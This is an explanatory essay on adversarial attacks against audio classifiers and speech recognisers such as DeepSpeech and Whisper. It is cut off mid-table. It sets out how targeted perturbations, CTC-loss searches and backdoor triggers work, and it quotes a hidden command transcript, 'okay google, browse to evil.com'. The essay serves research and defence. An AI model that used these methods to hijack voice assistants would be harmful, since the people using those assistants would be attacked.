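# Adversarial robustness of audio classifiers, and the gap between correct labels and faithful hearing

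## How an audio model turns sound into a label, and what it means to fool it

An audio classifier is a machine-learning model that gives a recording a label, such as "siren" or the keyword "stop". A speech recogniser returns the spoken words as text. Someone can completely change either model's output by altering a recording so slightly that a listener barely notices. The web page *Audio Adversarial Examples* has two recordings in which a listener hears "without the dataset the article is useless". DeepSpeech, an openly available speech recogniser, transcribes the first correctly but transcribes the second as "okay google, browse to evil.com".

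Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, the security researchers who made the pair, call the difference subtle and tell visitors to listen closely for it. *Adversarial attacks on modern speech-to-text*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, describes the acoustic differences as tiny and says the new transcript contradicts what any normal listener would write down.

The transcript alone doesn't show that the recogniser misheard the sentence. The model computes many thousands of intermediate numbers between the recording and the words, and these may or may not contain plenty of traces of the original sentence, even though the last step produced something else. Following one sound through a model makes it clearer where such traces could be.

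### From waveform to label

A classifier that chooses among ten keywords might receive a one-second clip of someone saying "stop". The recording device measures the air pressure at the microphone 16,000 times a second, a common rate for speech. Each measurement, or sample, becomes a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767, so the clip is a list of 16,000 numbers, called the waveform. The waveform can represent frequencies up to 8,000 hertz, half the sampling rate, because representing a wave requires at least two samples per cycle.

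Many models next convert the waveform into a spectrogram, a grid of how much energy the sound has at each moment and frequency. The textbook chapter *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* gives the usual recipe. Software slides a window of 25 milliseconds (400 samples) along the clip in steps of 10 milliseconds (160 samples), which gives about 100 overlapping slices, or frames. A Fourier transform works out the energy of each frame at each frequency. The software then pools these energies into 80 or 128 bands, narrow for low frequencies and wide for high ones. The spacing of the bands follows the mel scale, on which equal steps sound like equal steps in pitch:

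m = 1127 · ln(1 + f / 700)

Here f is the frequency in hertz and m is the same frequency in mels. The range from 0 to 1,000 hertz spans 1,000 mels, while the equally wide range from 7,000 to 8,000 hertz spans only about 138. The last step is to take the logarithm of each band's energy, because the ear is less sensitive to small differences between loud sounds than between quiet ones. With 128 bands, the clip is now a grid of about 12,800 numbers.

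The spectrogram roughly imitates human hearing in a couple of ways. It also discards the phase, which is the point in its cycle at which each component wave starts. For example, flipping the sign of every sample in a clip inverts the waveform but leaves the spectrogram exactly the same.

The frames then go to an encoder. *Automatic Speech Recognition* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the one in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Two convolutional layers, which are banks of small learned filters, pass over the frames three at a time. The second layer moves two frames at each step, which halves the length of the sequence and leaves one vector of 1,280 numbers for every 20 milliseconds, or 50 vectors for the clip. A stack of transformer blocks then revises the vectors repeatedly, and every block can use information from all the vectors to revise each one. HuBERT, another speech model,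 uses the raw waveform instead of a spectrogram. Its seven convolutional layers shorten the waveform by a factor of 320, which also gives 50 vectors a second.

What remains is the readout. A simple keyword classifier might average the 50 vectors into one and compute from it a score z for each of its ten labels. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(label i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

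Suppose "stop" scores 4.0, "go" 3.5 and "no" 1.0, and the other seven labels score far lower. Softmax gives the first three about 60%, 37% and 3%, and the model outputs "stop". Now suppose a change in the sound raises only the score for "go", from 3.5 to 4.1. Softmax then gives "go" 51% and "stop" 46%, so the model outputs "go" even though its score for "stop" hasn't changed.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how little information a label contains. One choice out of ten is a little over three bits. Fifty vectors of 1,280 numbers can hold far more, about the word and also about the speaker and the room, but the readout outputs only the label.

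### Where classifiers, recognisers and audio-language models part ways

The three kinds of model can share much of this chain and differ most in how they produce their output. A sound classifier scores the labels on a fixed list. When sounds overlap, such as a siren and traffic, it may score each label independently and output every label whose score passes a threshold.

A speech recogniser has no such list. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, the paper behind the demonstration page, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out that the number of possible phrases grows exponentially, so no model could score them all. DeepSpeech instead processes 50 frames a second and produces, for each frame, a probability distribution over the letters, the space and a special blank. To get text, the software looks for a likely sequence of these characters, merges repeats and deletes blanks, so that "s s t t o o – p"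 becomes "stop". Many sequences reduce to the same phrase, and the phrase's probability is the sum of their probabilities.

Whisper finishes differently. Its decoder writes the transcript one token (a letter or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the encoder's vectors X and on the text so far:

P(y_1, …, y_n | X) = Π_i P(y_i | y_1, …, y_{i−1}, X)

Jurafsky and Martin describe the decoder as essentially a language model conditioned on the sound. A wrong word can therefore come from the sound or from text patterns the decoder has learned, and one wrong token changes the probabilities of every later token.

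An audio-language model has an even larger readout. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides these systems into an acoustic encoder, a projector that converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model can take in, and the language model. The user asks a question in text and gets a free-form answer, so the model can answer one question about a clip correctly and the next incorrectly. According to evaluations the survey cites, what the language model learned from text before it received any audio also affects its answers considerably. A wrong answer therefore has more possible sources than in a keyword classifier and is weaker evidence about the encoder.

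### The vocabulary of attacks

Write x for the original waveform and δ for a second signal of the same length. Their sum, x' = x + δ, is an attacked clip, and δ is the perturbation. The literature calls x' an audio adversarial example. For the one-second clip δ is another list of 16,000 numbers, and the attacker has to search for a list that works. The search needs a loss L, a number that is small when the model's output agrees with a given answer and large when it doesn't. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025), a survey, gives the two standard forms:

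- targeted attack: choose δ to minimise L(f(x + δ), y_target)
- untargeted attack: choose δ to maximise L(f(x + δ), y)

Here f is the model, y is the correct answer and y_target is a wrong answer the attacker has picked. Both forms also require that people cannot tell x' from x. Attackers usually limit the size of δ instead, since a computer can check that limit. Read strictly, the requirement would exclude the opening pair, because its makers say the difference is audible.

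Carlini and Wagner considered untargeted attacks on speech recognisers mostly uninteresting, because an attacker gains little from making a system output "test sentense" for "test sentence". *TransferBreaker* (2026) argues that someone trying to evade automatic transcription, content moderation, keyword search or an audit log needs only an unreliable transcript, whatever the errors. The later view seems right, and Carlini and Wagner's example of a single misspelling is about as mild as an untargeted attack can be. A proof that no perturbation within some limit changes the correct output also rules out targeted attacks within that limit. But a proof against attacks aimed at one label doesn't rule out untargeted attacks, because a model that can't be made to output "go" might still be made to output "no".

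Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system. The attacker can then compute the gradient, which shows for each of the 16,000 samples whether raising or lowering it slightly would increase the loss. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the model. The attacker can query the model repeatedly and work from its scores or final labels, which Vassilev and colleagues say typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries with recent methods. Alternatively, the attacker can craft the attack on a different model and hope that it also works on the target. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) uses this second method, with full access to a public stand-in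 model and no use of the target while generating the attack. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) acknowledges that deployed systems rarely expose their internals, but it values white-box results as an upper bound on what attacks can do. Only the best possible white-box attack gives that bound, since other attacks could outperform a weaker one.

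In an attacked clip, unlike a merely noisy one, someone has fitted the added sound to the model. Ordinary noise from a street or an open car window also raises a speech recogniser's error rate. Carlini and Wagner found that adding a little random noise to an attacked clip removed the attacker's transcript, while ordinary clips kept theirs under the same noise. The amount of added sound therefore cannot explain the attack's effect; its exact shape matters. Adding noise is not a reliable test for an attack, however, because they could also build attacked clips that survived it, using a perturbation about 10 decibels louder.

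In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the model itself. During training, the attacker adds examples that carry a particular pattern, called the trigger, so that the model learns to give a chosen label whenever the trigger is present. Vassilev and colleagues cite an audio case in which an adversary injects an unnoticeable trigger into live speech, after optimising the trigger and the model together during training. The most similar ordinary attack is a universal perturbation, a single δ that works on many recordings, but it targets a model that nobody has tampered with. This distinction matters for studying what a model still registers, because an ordinary attack reveals the effects of ordinary training rather than something an attacker taught the model.

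### Two measurements: how loud, and how wrong

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the original sound with the power of the perturbation, on a logarithmic scale in decibels. Power is the average of the squared samples:

SNR = 10 · log10(P_x / P_δ), with P_x = (1/N) · Σ x_i²

If the clip's samples have a typical (root-mean-square) size of 1,000 and the perturbation's samples have a typical size of 10, the clip has 10,000 times the power of the perturbation, and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 40 decibels. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation relative to the clip.

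Some papers measure loudness differently. Carlini and Wagner compare the largest sample of the perturbation with the largest sample of the original, and report the result as a negative number. Decibel figures from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking how each was measured. For example, suppose a perturbation is one click, a single sample of size 1,000, in a one-second clip with a peak of 10,000 and a typical size of 1,000. By peaks, the click is 20 decibels below the speech. By power, the SNR is 42 decibels, because the average spreads the click's energy over 16,000 samples.

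Neither formula measures what people notice. The sign-flipped clip is an extreme example. Turning x into −x means adding −2x, a perturbation with four times the power of the original, so the SNR is −6 decibels. Yet played on its own, the flipped clip sounds the same as the original to practically anyone. The same problem arises with the attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, which converts speech into internal features, perturbs those, and uses a vocoder (a program that generates sound from such features) to build a new waveform. The new waveform may differ from the original at nearly every sample for reasons that have little to do with how it sounds.

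For transcripts the usual measure is word error rate (WER). One counts the fewest word changes that separate the transcript from what the speaker said:

WER = 100% · (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, missing and inserted words, and N is the number of words spoken. If someone says "turn off the kitchen light" and the recogniser outputs "turn on the kitchen light", one of the five words is wrong, so the WER is 20%. The output "please turn off the kitchen lights" has one insertion and one substitution, so its WER is 40%, though these errors would do no harm. The opening example has a WER of 100%. The rate can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors.

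A word error rate (WER) under attack is meaningful only when compared with the WER without an attack, which varies with the recording conditions. Jurafsky and Martin report that good systems from 2023–24 had a WER of 1.4% on clearly read audiobooks and 25.5% on dinner-party conversation recorded with distant microphones. WER is the wrong measure of success for a targeted attack because it counts errors of any kind. Carlini and Wagner count an attack as successful only when the output exactly matches the attacker's phrase.

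### Three senses in which perception may stay intact

Researchers who study attacks tend to add that the attacks leave human perception intact. Vassilev and colleagues write that humans still recognise an altered image as part of its original class, and in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* the attacker aims to preserve the perceived speech content and quality. The phrase "perception stays intact" can also refer to the model, in two largely unrelated senses.

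The claim about people concerns *audibility*, or how noticeable a perturbation is to listeners. Audibility is a property of the attacked clip, not of the model. Only listening tests measure it directly; SNR is a stand-in. These tests should measure separately whether listeners notice a difference and whether they still hear the original words, because a person may hear an obvious hiss and write down every word correctly. Carlini and Wagner argued that a small enough perturbation will be imperceptible and encouraged readers to listen for themselves, which is reasonable but doesn't measure audibility.

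*Surviving information* is what someone can still decode about the original sound from the model's internal vectors after an attack or an error. The words "without the dataset" are clearly recoverable from the input, since x' is nearly x, but they may stop being recoverable at some later stage. Researchers investigate this with probes, which are small classifiers trained on the internal vectors, and with other measurements inside the model. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Recovery experiments, which try to get the original label back by processing the attacked clip, are less direct evidence because they may succeed by removing the perturbation before the clip reaches the encoder.

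*Perceptual fidelity* is how closely a model's internal representation matches human hearing in which sounds it treats as the same or different. It is a property of the model, measured across many sounds, and measuring it doesn't require an attack. The main evidence comes from synthesised sounds, especially model metamers, which produce nearly the same internal vectors as a natural sound but which people may hear as something completely different.

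A representation can preserve all the information in a sound without reflecting how people hear it. A "model" that simply stored the waveform would lose nothing, but it would represent a clip and its sign-flipped copy as opposites, even though they sound the same to a listener. A log-mel spectrogram permanently discards the phase, yet it represents these two clips identically, which matches what the listener hears.

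Attack experiments on their own measure none of the three, whether researchers feed the files straight into the model or play them through a loudspeaker in a room. They measure label accuracy, the share of clips the model labels correctly, and robust accuracy, the same share when the clips are attacked within a stated limit. On their own, mathematical guarantees about a label don't measure any of the three either. Two models could have identical robust accuracy even if one keeps nearly the whole sentence in its vectors and the other has lost it by the second layer.

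## Why a small change in the sound can flip the label

An attacker who may add only a faint signal to a one-second clip can still spread it over 16,000 samples. If the model adds up evidence from all of them, the tiny changes can together have a large effect on its output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this arithmetic to explain why attacks work. Its experiments were on images, as in most theoretical work on attacks since, but the arithmetic is the same for sound.

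### Thousands of tiny changes

Take a classifier that computes one score from the waveform and outputs "stop" if the score is positive and "go" if it is negative:

score = w · x = Σ w_i · x_i

Each sample x_i has its own weight w_i. Suppose the samples lie between −1 and 1, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each sample by at most 0.001. To increase the score as much as possible, the attacker adds 0.001 to every sample with a positive weight and subtracts 0.001 from every sample with a negative one. Each change raises the score by 0.01 × 0.001, so the 16,000 changes together raise it by 0.16. In general, the shift is ε · m · n, where ε is the change per sample, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of samples.

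Random noise of the same size changes the score far less. About half of its changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel, and the remainder grows only with the square root of n. Here the remainder is typically 0.01 × 0.001 × √16,000, or about 0.0013, which is about 126 times smaller than the effect of the aligned perturbation.

If the speech has an average level of 0.05, it is fifty times as large as the perturbation, and the SNR is 20 · log10(0.05 / 0.001), or about 34 decibels. But if the speech samples agree in sign with the weights no more often than chance, the speech contributes about 0.06 to the score, less than half of what the perturbation contributes. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", meaning that a linear model responds to whatever signal best matches its weights, even when other signals are much stronger.

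The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a perturbation that exactly reverses any such score:

x' = x − 2 · (w · x) · sign(w) / Σ|w_i|

For a score of 0.06, this changes each sample by 0.00075 and makes the score −0.06. A change slightly more than half as large would flip the label. A clip with a score of 1 would need a much louder perturbation, so not every clip is easy to attack.

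Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough, because their designers choose nearly linear components that are easy to train. The argument suggests a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every input number by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(∇_x L)

On images of handwritten digits, this single step made one network misclassify 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The step was large, a quarter of the range from black to white, though people could still read the digits. After training on digits with random noise of the same size, the network still misclassified 86.2% of attacked images. Adversarial training, which uses attacked images with their correct labels, reduced the error rate to 17.9%, so the direction of the change evidently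 mattered much more than its size.

Earlier researchers had blamed adversarial examples on extreme non-linearity. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) recounts that they pictured attacked inputs as rare pockets scattered among ordinary ones, like rational numbers among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues found instead that a wrong label persisted over a long stretch of the gradient direction. Separately trained models also often made the same mistake on the same attacked image, which would be odd if each had its own pockets.

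*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) claims to have falsified the linear account. The networks it studied consist of many linear pieces joined together. An image and its attacked copy lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. This refutes the strict linear account. But the number of pieces on a path doesn't show how much the slope changes between them, and the slope determines whether small changes add up. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) compared networks trained in several ways and found that the average size of the gradient predicted their vulnerability almost perfectly, even under attacks that take many steps. An approximately linear account therefore still looks right for much of the effect.

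### Do longer inputs make it worse?

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that the aligned shift, ε · m · n, usually grows with the square root of n, because the typical weight size m is smaller for longer clips. Designers usually start training with weights near 1/√n in size, because larger ones would make the signal grow from layer to layer. For 16,000 samples that is about 0.008, close to the 0.01 in the example. With such weights, the shift is ε · √n, so four times as many samples double it rather than quadruple it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the same growth for a wide class of networks before training. They then enlarged small photographs by copying pixels, trained a network on each size, and found that the growth persisted after training.

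In their experiments, strengthening adversarial training also weakened the growth in vulnerability and eventually removed it. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) reports a similar result for a linear model on enlarged digits. Under attack at 112 pixels a side, the model kept about a tenth of its relative accuracy without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and practically all of it with weight decay. Enlarging a digit by copying its pixels adds no information, so these results show that ordinary training handles extra inputs badly, not that long inputs are inherently fragile.

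A more pessimistic explanation is that small changes can flip labels because of the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial dataset of points on two concentric spheres in many dimensions. They proved a bound, which holds for any model, relating a classifier's error rate to the average distance from a data point to the nearest error. Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a network that made no errors on 10 million random points from the spheres, even though its boundary was in the wrong place along most axes and so some points were misclassified. In many dimensions, a misclassified region can be so small that random sampling is unlikely to find it, yet still be close to almost every data point.

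Shafahi and colleagues proved a related result for inputs spread over a cube with n dimensions. An input is either already misclassified, or has an attacked version within a mean squared change of γ, with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ))

U is the highest density of the class, which is 1 if the class fills the cube evenly and larger otherwise. The formula applies to the one-second clip once its samples are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For the perturbation at 34 decibels, the bound is below zero even with U = 1, so it guarantees nothing. At 20 decibels, the bound reaches about 63%, but only if the class fills the cube evenly, in which case its sounds would be white noise.

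Real data are nothing like that. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) confirmed this for images in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They estimated that the share of the cube each class of image occupies shrinks at least exponentially as resolution rises, which makes U grow so fast that the guarantee becomes meaningless. Attacks still got easier as resolution rose. They prepared the same images at 64 to 400 pixels a side and attacked the most robust model they had at each size. The mean squared change needed for a 90% success rate fell by a factor of about 6 on one dataset and over 20 on another.

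The number of pixels had grown 39-fold. If the required change per pixel fell with the square root of that number, the squared change would fall by a factor of 39. For the best-defended models, it fell by somewhat less. For the undefended models, the factor varied widely, from about 6.5 to about 130 on two of the datasets. An attack aimed at a chosen label required roughly two to four times the squared change of an untargeted attack, or 3 to 6 decibels more. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the data or the networks.

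For sound, the corresponding tests would compare sampling rates or clip lengths. The mel spectrogram from the earlier example has 12,800 numbers, nearly as many as the waveform, so using it would barely shorten the input. A ten-second recording has ten times as many samples for an attacker to change as a one-second one, which should make it easier to flip a single label for the whole recording. If the output is a transcript, the attacker also has more words to change, so the advantage of a longer recording might disappear.

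### What the readout ignores

A network can transform the waveform in complicated ways, but its last step is often linear. The ten-keyword classifier described earlier averages its internal vectors into one vector h and computes each label's score from it with a separate set of weights. Leaving out constants, the lead of "stop" over "go" is

z_stop − z_go = (w_stop − w_go) · h

The choice between these two labels therefore depends only on the component of h along the weight difference. Suppose h has length 20, the weight difference has length 1, and "stop" leads by 2. The shortest way to close the gap is to move h directly against the weight difference. The label flips once h has moved slightly more than 2, or just over a tenth of its length.

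A second readout with weights at right angles to that move gives exactly the same output as before. It might identify the speaker or, if training has left traces of the word along more than one direction, even the word. Suppose "stop" clips usually measure +3 and "go" clips −3 along some direction that the classifier's readout doesn't use. A probe that reads this direction would still return "stop" for the attacked clip.

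There are many such directions, because a choice among ten labels depends on at most nine of the 1,280 dimensions of h. A readout for 28 characters, like DeepSpeech's, depends on at most 27 in each frame. This reasoning doesn't apply directly to Whisper or to an audio-language model, because their decoders process the encoder's vectors in many non-linear steps and could use any part of them.

The example also assumes that the attack moves h only as far as needed to change the label. The attacker's loss depends only on the output, so it doesn't limit how far h moves in other directions. If the attack moved h by 15 in total, with just over 2 against the weight difference, the component at right angles would be almost 14.9. That could erase the information about both the speaker and the word, and the label would still be "go". So the geometry proves that information can survive in h when the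 label is wrong, but not that it does in any real network.

### When the perturbation carries real evidence

In the linear account, the perturbation only has to match the weights, whether or not it means anything. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the weights point in those directions because the patterns there actually predict the label.

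A feature here is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. When there are two possible labels, the label y is +1 or −1.

- A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average: E[y · f(x)] > 0.
- It is robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation of each input: E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0.
- A *non-robust feature* is useful but fails under attack.

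Suppose most "stop" clips in a training set come from a device with a faint hum at 7,000 hertz. Let f be +1 when the hum is present and −1 when it is absent, and label "stop" +1 and "go" −1. If f matches the label in 80% of the clips, its usefulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An attacker who can add or cancel the hum in any clip can make f wrong every time, which lowers the average to −1. A person telling "stop" from "go" would ignore the hum, but training a model only to get labels right rewards it for using the hum.

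Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They perturbed each training image until a standard model assigned it a wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, every image in the new training set looked mislabelled. They then trained a new model on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels. When the wrong classes were picked at random, the model got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a second version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so a model that relied on the visible content would give wrong answers. The model trained on that version still got 43.7% right, which it could only have learned to do from the perturbations.

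Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that an attack may also strengthen faint traces of ordinary, robust features. He calculated that these traces could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random-label version. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had designed the fixed-label version to rule this out, since robust features there count against the right answer. The reply seems adequate, but it means 43.7% is the figure to rely on.

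Nakkiran (2019) posed a harder challenge in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He built perturbations that fooled one network but not ten others trained in the same way. They fooled the target network 98.6% of the time. They fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these perturbations, the new model got 2.5% of ordinary images right, compared with 23.7% for the standard attack, so his perturbations apparently contained nothing useful to learn. He also trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with a tenth of the labels deliberately wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel on this task, but the network had memorised the wrong labels and could be fooled by changes of 0.01.

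Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They said they had never claimed that all attacks use predictive features, only that some do, and that fixing a model's flaws therefore won't eliminate attacks. They also pointed out that the attacks from which a new model learned nothing were the ones that failed to transfer, as their theory predicts. Their position still holds, but it is weaker than the original paper's title suggests, because whether a perturbation contains real evidence depends on how the attacker made it.

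*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) narrows the claim further. The non-robust patterns that worked well in ordinary training with labels were of little use in self-supervised learning, where a model learns from the structure of unlabelled data. Attacks also hardly transferred between models trained in these two ways. Speech encoders such as HuBERT learn from unlabelled recordings, so if the finding holds for sound, an attack built on a conventional keyword classifier may reveal little about these encoders.

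### What each account implies for intact perception

The two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. Ilyas and colleagues describe a classifier as a weighted sum of features, so small changes can add up in their account too. The accounts differ on what the model has detected when it outputs "go" for an attacked recording of "stop".

If the perturbation is a meaningless pattern that happens to match the weights, "the model heard 'go'" would be a poor description, because the model hasn't detected anything characteristic of that word. The original word may still be intact in the internal vectors, and the label flips because the scores respond too strongly to a pattern that ordinary recordings hardly contain.

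If the perturbation carries non-robust features, the model has detected a pattern that usually does accompany "go". The clip still contains the audible features of "stop", so a model that computes both kinds of feature would have evidence for both words. In a sense the model's perception is working normally, but its perceptual fidelity is poor because it treats two clips as different when people treat them as the same. Ilyas and colleagues call attacks a fundamentally human phenomenon because people chose the standard of similarity that the model violates.

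An experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, described in the LessWrong essay, fits this view. They trained image models to resist small perturbations, then attacked them with larger ones that were still small compared with the usual difference between two photographs. The attacks also changed what people thought the images showed, while random changes of the same size did not. Once training had made the models less sensitive to patterns that people ignore, an attacker had to use patterns that people notice, though the same may not hold for hearing.

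These accounts also imply different things about a model's internal vectors. If an attacked "stop" clip carries real features of "go", its vectors should partly resemble those of genuine "go" clips. One of Nakkiran's perturbations could instead produce vectors unlike those of any natural clip. But neither account implies anything about whether the original word can still be decoded from the vectors, because both explain only why the output crosses the decision boundary.

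Theory does give a minimum. To flip the label, h must move at least as far as the lead divided by the length of the weight difference, which was 2 in the example. No argument so far requires it to move further. A maximum would need a limit on how much the layers can amplify a change in the sound, and where someone can prove such a limit, it also yields a certified radius. Engstrom and colleagues suggest a practical measure for any layer h:

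R = E[max_δ ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖] / E[‖h(x_1) − h(x_2)‖]

The numerator is the furthest that an allowed perturbation can move the layer's output, and the denominator is the usual distance between the layer's outputs for two different inputs. If clips in the example are typically 28 apart (the distance between two vectors of length 20 at right angles), a maximum move of 2 gives R = 0.07. The attacked clip would still be much closer to its original than to most other sounds. With R near 1, an attack could move the vector as far as the typical distance to an unrelated clip, though the attacks people use might move it much less. Finding out how far they move it requires measuring each layer's output on attacked audio.

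## Attack experiments on speech recognisers

An attacker has to change only one decision to make a keyword classifier output "go" instead of "stop", but making a speech recogniser output a chosen sentence means changing dozens of decisions and getting them in the right order. In 2017 the best targeted attack on speech recognisers, Houdini, could only produce phrases that sounded similar to the original, and its developers suspected that speech was a much harder target than images. A year later, in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner could produce any phrase they chose.

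The attacker has white-box access to DeepSpeech and feeds the audio file directly into the model, so no loudspeaker or microphone distorts it. These conditions favour the attacker, so the experiment tests whether a suitable perturbation exists, not whether someone could use it on a phone across the room.

### Scoring a phrase without knowing its timing

A target phrase doesn't specify which of DeepSpeech's frames each letter should occupy, so the attacker can't simply score it frame by frame. The connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which developers also use to train such recognisers, gets around this by adding up every possible timing:

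CTC loss = −ln Σ_π Π_i p_i(π_i)

Here π is an alignment, which assigns one character or blank to each frame. The sum covers every alignment that becomes the target phrase once the software merges repeats and deletes blanks. p_i(π_i) is the probability the model gives to the alignment's character or blank in frame i.

Suppose a clip has only three frames, the target is "go", and the model outputs these probabilities:

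| Character | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| o | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| blank | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Five alignments give "go": "g g o" (probability 0.072), "g o o" (0.18), "g o –" (0.09), "g – o" (0.108) and "– g o" (0.036). These probabilities add up to 0.486, so the loss is about 0.72. If a perturbation raised the sum to 0.99, the loss would fall to 0.01. A real clip has far too many alignments to list, but a standard algorithm computes the sum efficiently. The attacker can then backpropagate through the network and the spectrogram to get the gradient of the loss with respect to every sample of the waveform.

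### The search for the quietest perturbation

Carlini and Wagner looked for the δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · CTC loss(x + δ, target), with the peak of δ no higher than τ

The first term keeps the perturbation quiet, the second pushes the transcript towards the target, and c sets the balance between them. The search starts with a high limit τ and lowers it each time it finds a perturbation that produces the target phrase, stopping when it can't find another. This method was necessary because a search that minimised the peak directly tended to oscillate without settling. Each search ran for up to 5,000 steps, or about an hour on one graphics card.

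"Audio Adversarial Examples: Targeted Attacks on Speech-to-Text" tested its attack on the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, a public collection of recorded sentences, with ten wrong target phrases picked at random for each clip. The attack succeeded on all 1,000 pairs of clip and phrase. On average, the peak of the perturbation was 31 decibels below the peak of the speech, or about one thirty-fifth of its size. The 95% interval ran from −45 to −15 decibels, and at −15 decibels the perturbation's peak is more than a sixth of the speech's.

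Each extra character in the target phrase required about 0.1 decibels more distortion. Longer original recordings were easier to attack, apparently because silencing letters takes less distortion than creating them. In a long recording, the attacker can silence the unwanted letters and keep those that already fit the target, but in a short recording the attacker has to create new letters. Making DeepSpeech output nothing took distortion of less than −45 decibels, while making it transcribe classical music as a chosen sentence took −20 decibels on average and four times as many steps.

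The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the gradient, could cause errors in DeepSpeech's transcripts but could not make it output a chosen phrase. The loss fell quickly at first, then levelled off well before reaching the target. Carlini and Wagner concluded that linearity does not hold for audio. That seems too strong, because a single step was enough to cause errors. A more modest reading is that a recogniser is roughly linear close to the original clip, where ordinary errors are, but a chosen sentence is usually too far away to reach in one straight step.

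### One clip, two transcripts

The CTC loss makes perturbations louder than they need to be. If DeepSpeech outputs "gate" and the target is "game", only the third letter has to change, yet the loss also falls when the attack makes the "g" more certain. Carlini and Wagner added a second stage that keeps the alignment from the first attack and uses a different loss. In each frame, the new loss measures how far the target character's score is below the highest score of any other character, and it is zero once the target character scores highest. Each frame also has its own weight, so one difficult letter doesn't make the attack louder everywhere else. The mean distortion fell from −31 to −38 decibels, which reduces the perturbation's peak amplitude by more than half.

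However, these quieter clips worked reliably only with a greedy decoder, the simpler of two programs that turn the frame probabilities into text. It picks the most likely character in every frame, while a beam-search decoder follows many alignments at once and looks for the most likely phrase. With beam search, the transcript was often closer to the target than to the original but didn't match the target exactly.

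The greedy decoder and a full search can produce different outputs from the same probabilities. Suppose the model gives the blank a probability of 0.6 and the letter "a" 0.4 in each of two frames. The greedy decoder picks the blank twice, an alignment with a probability of 0.36, and outputs nothing. But three alignments give "a" ("a a", "a –" and "– a", where "–" is the blank), and their probabilities add up to 0.64, so a full search would output "a".

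An attack's success rate applies to a network and a decoder together, so changing the decoder can change the result even if the network processes the sound in the same way. A transcript also gives little information about how narrowly each character outscored the alternatives. The second loss stops raising the target character's score once that character leads, so the original character could be a very close second in many frames. We don't know whether it usually was. The beam-search transcripts had moved towards the target, so the original sentence had evidently lost much of its lead, but a network can produce a wrong transcript while retaining almost any amount of evidence for the right one.

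### Whisper withstands noise but not attacks

DeepSpeech is an old model, and a recogniser trained on far more varied speech might have been harder to attack. Whisper, which OpenAI trained on roughly 680,000 hours of audio, copes unusually well with noise and unfamiliar recordings. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) tested whether this robustness also protected it from attacks.

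Their untargeted attack, projected gradient descent, raises the loss in 200 small steps. Whenever the perturbation gets too loud, the attack shrinks it back to the limit. They ran it on 75 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. For comparison, they added white noise as powerful as the speech, an SNR of 0 decibels. These SNRs compare power, so they aren't on the same scale as Carlini and Wagner's figures. The table gives word error rates in per cent. The baseline is SpeechBrain's model, trained only on LibriSpeech.

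| Model | No attack | White noise, 0 dB | Attack, 40 dB | Attack, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 5.8 | 93.2 | 96.1 | 103 |
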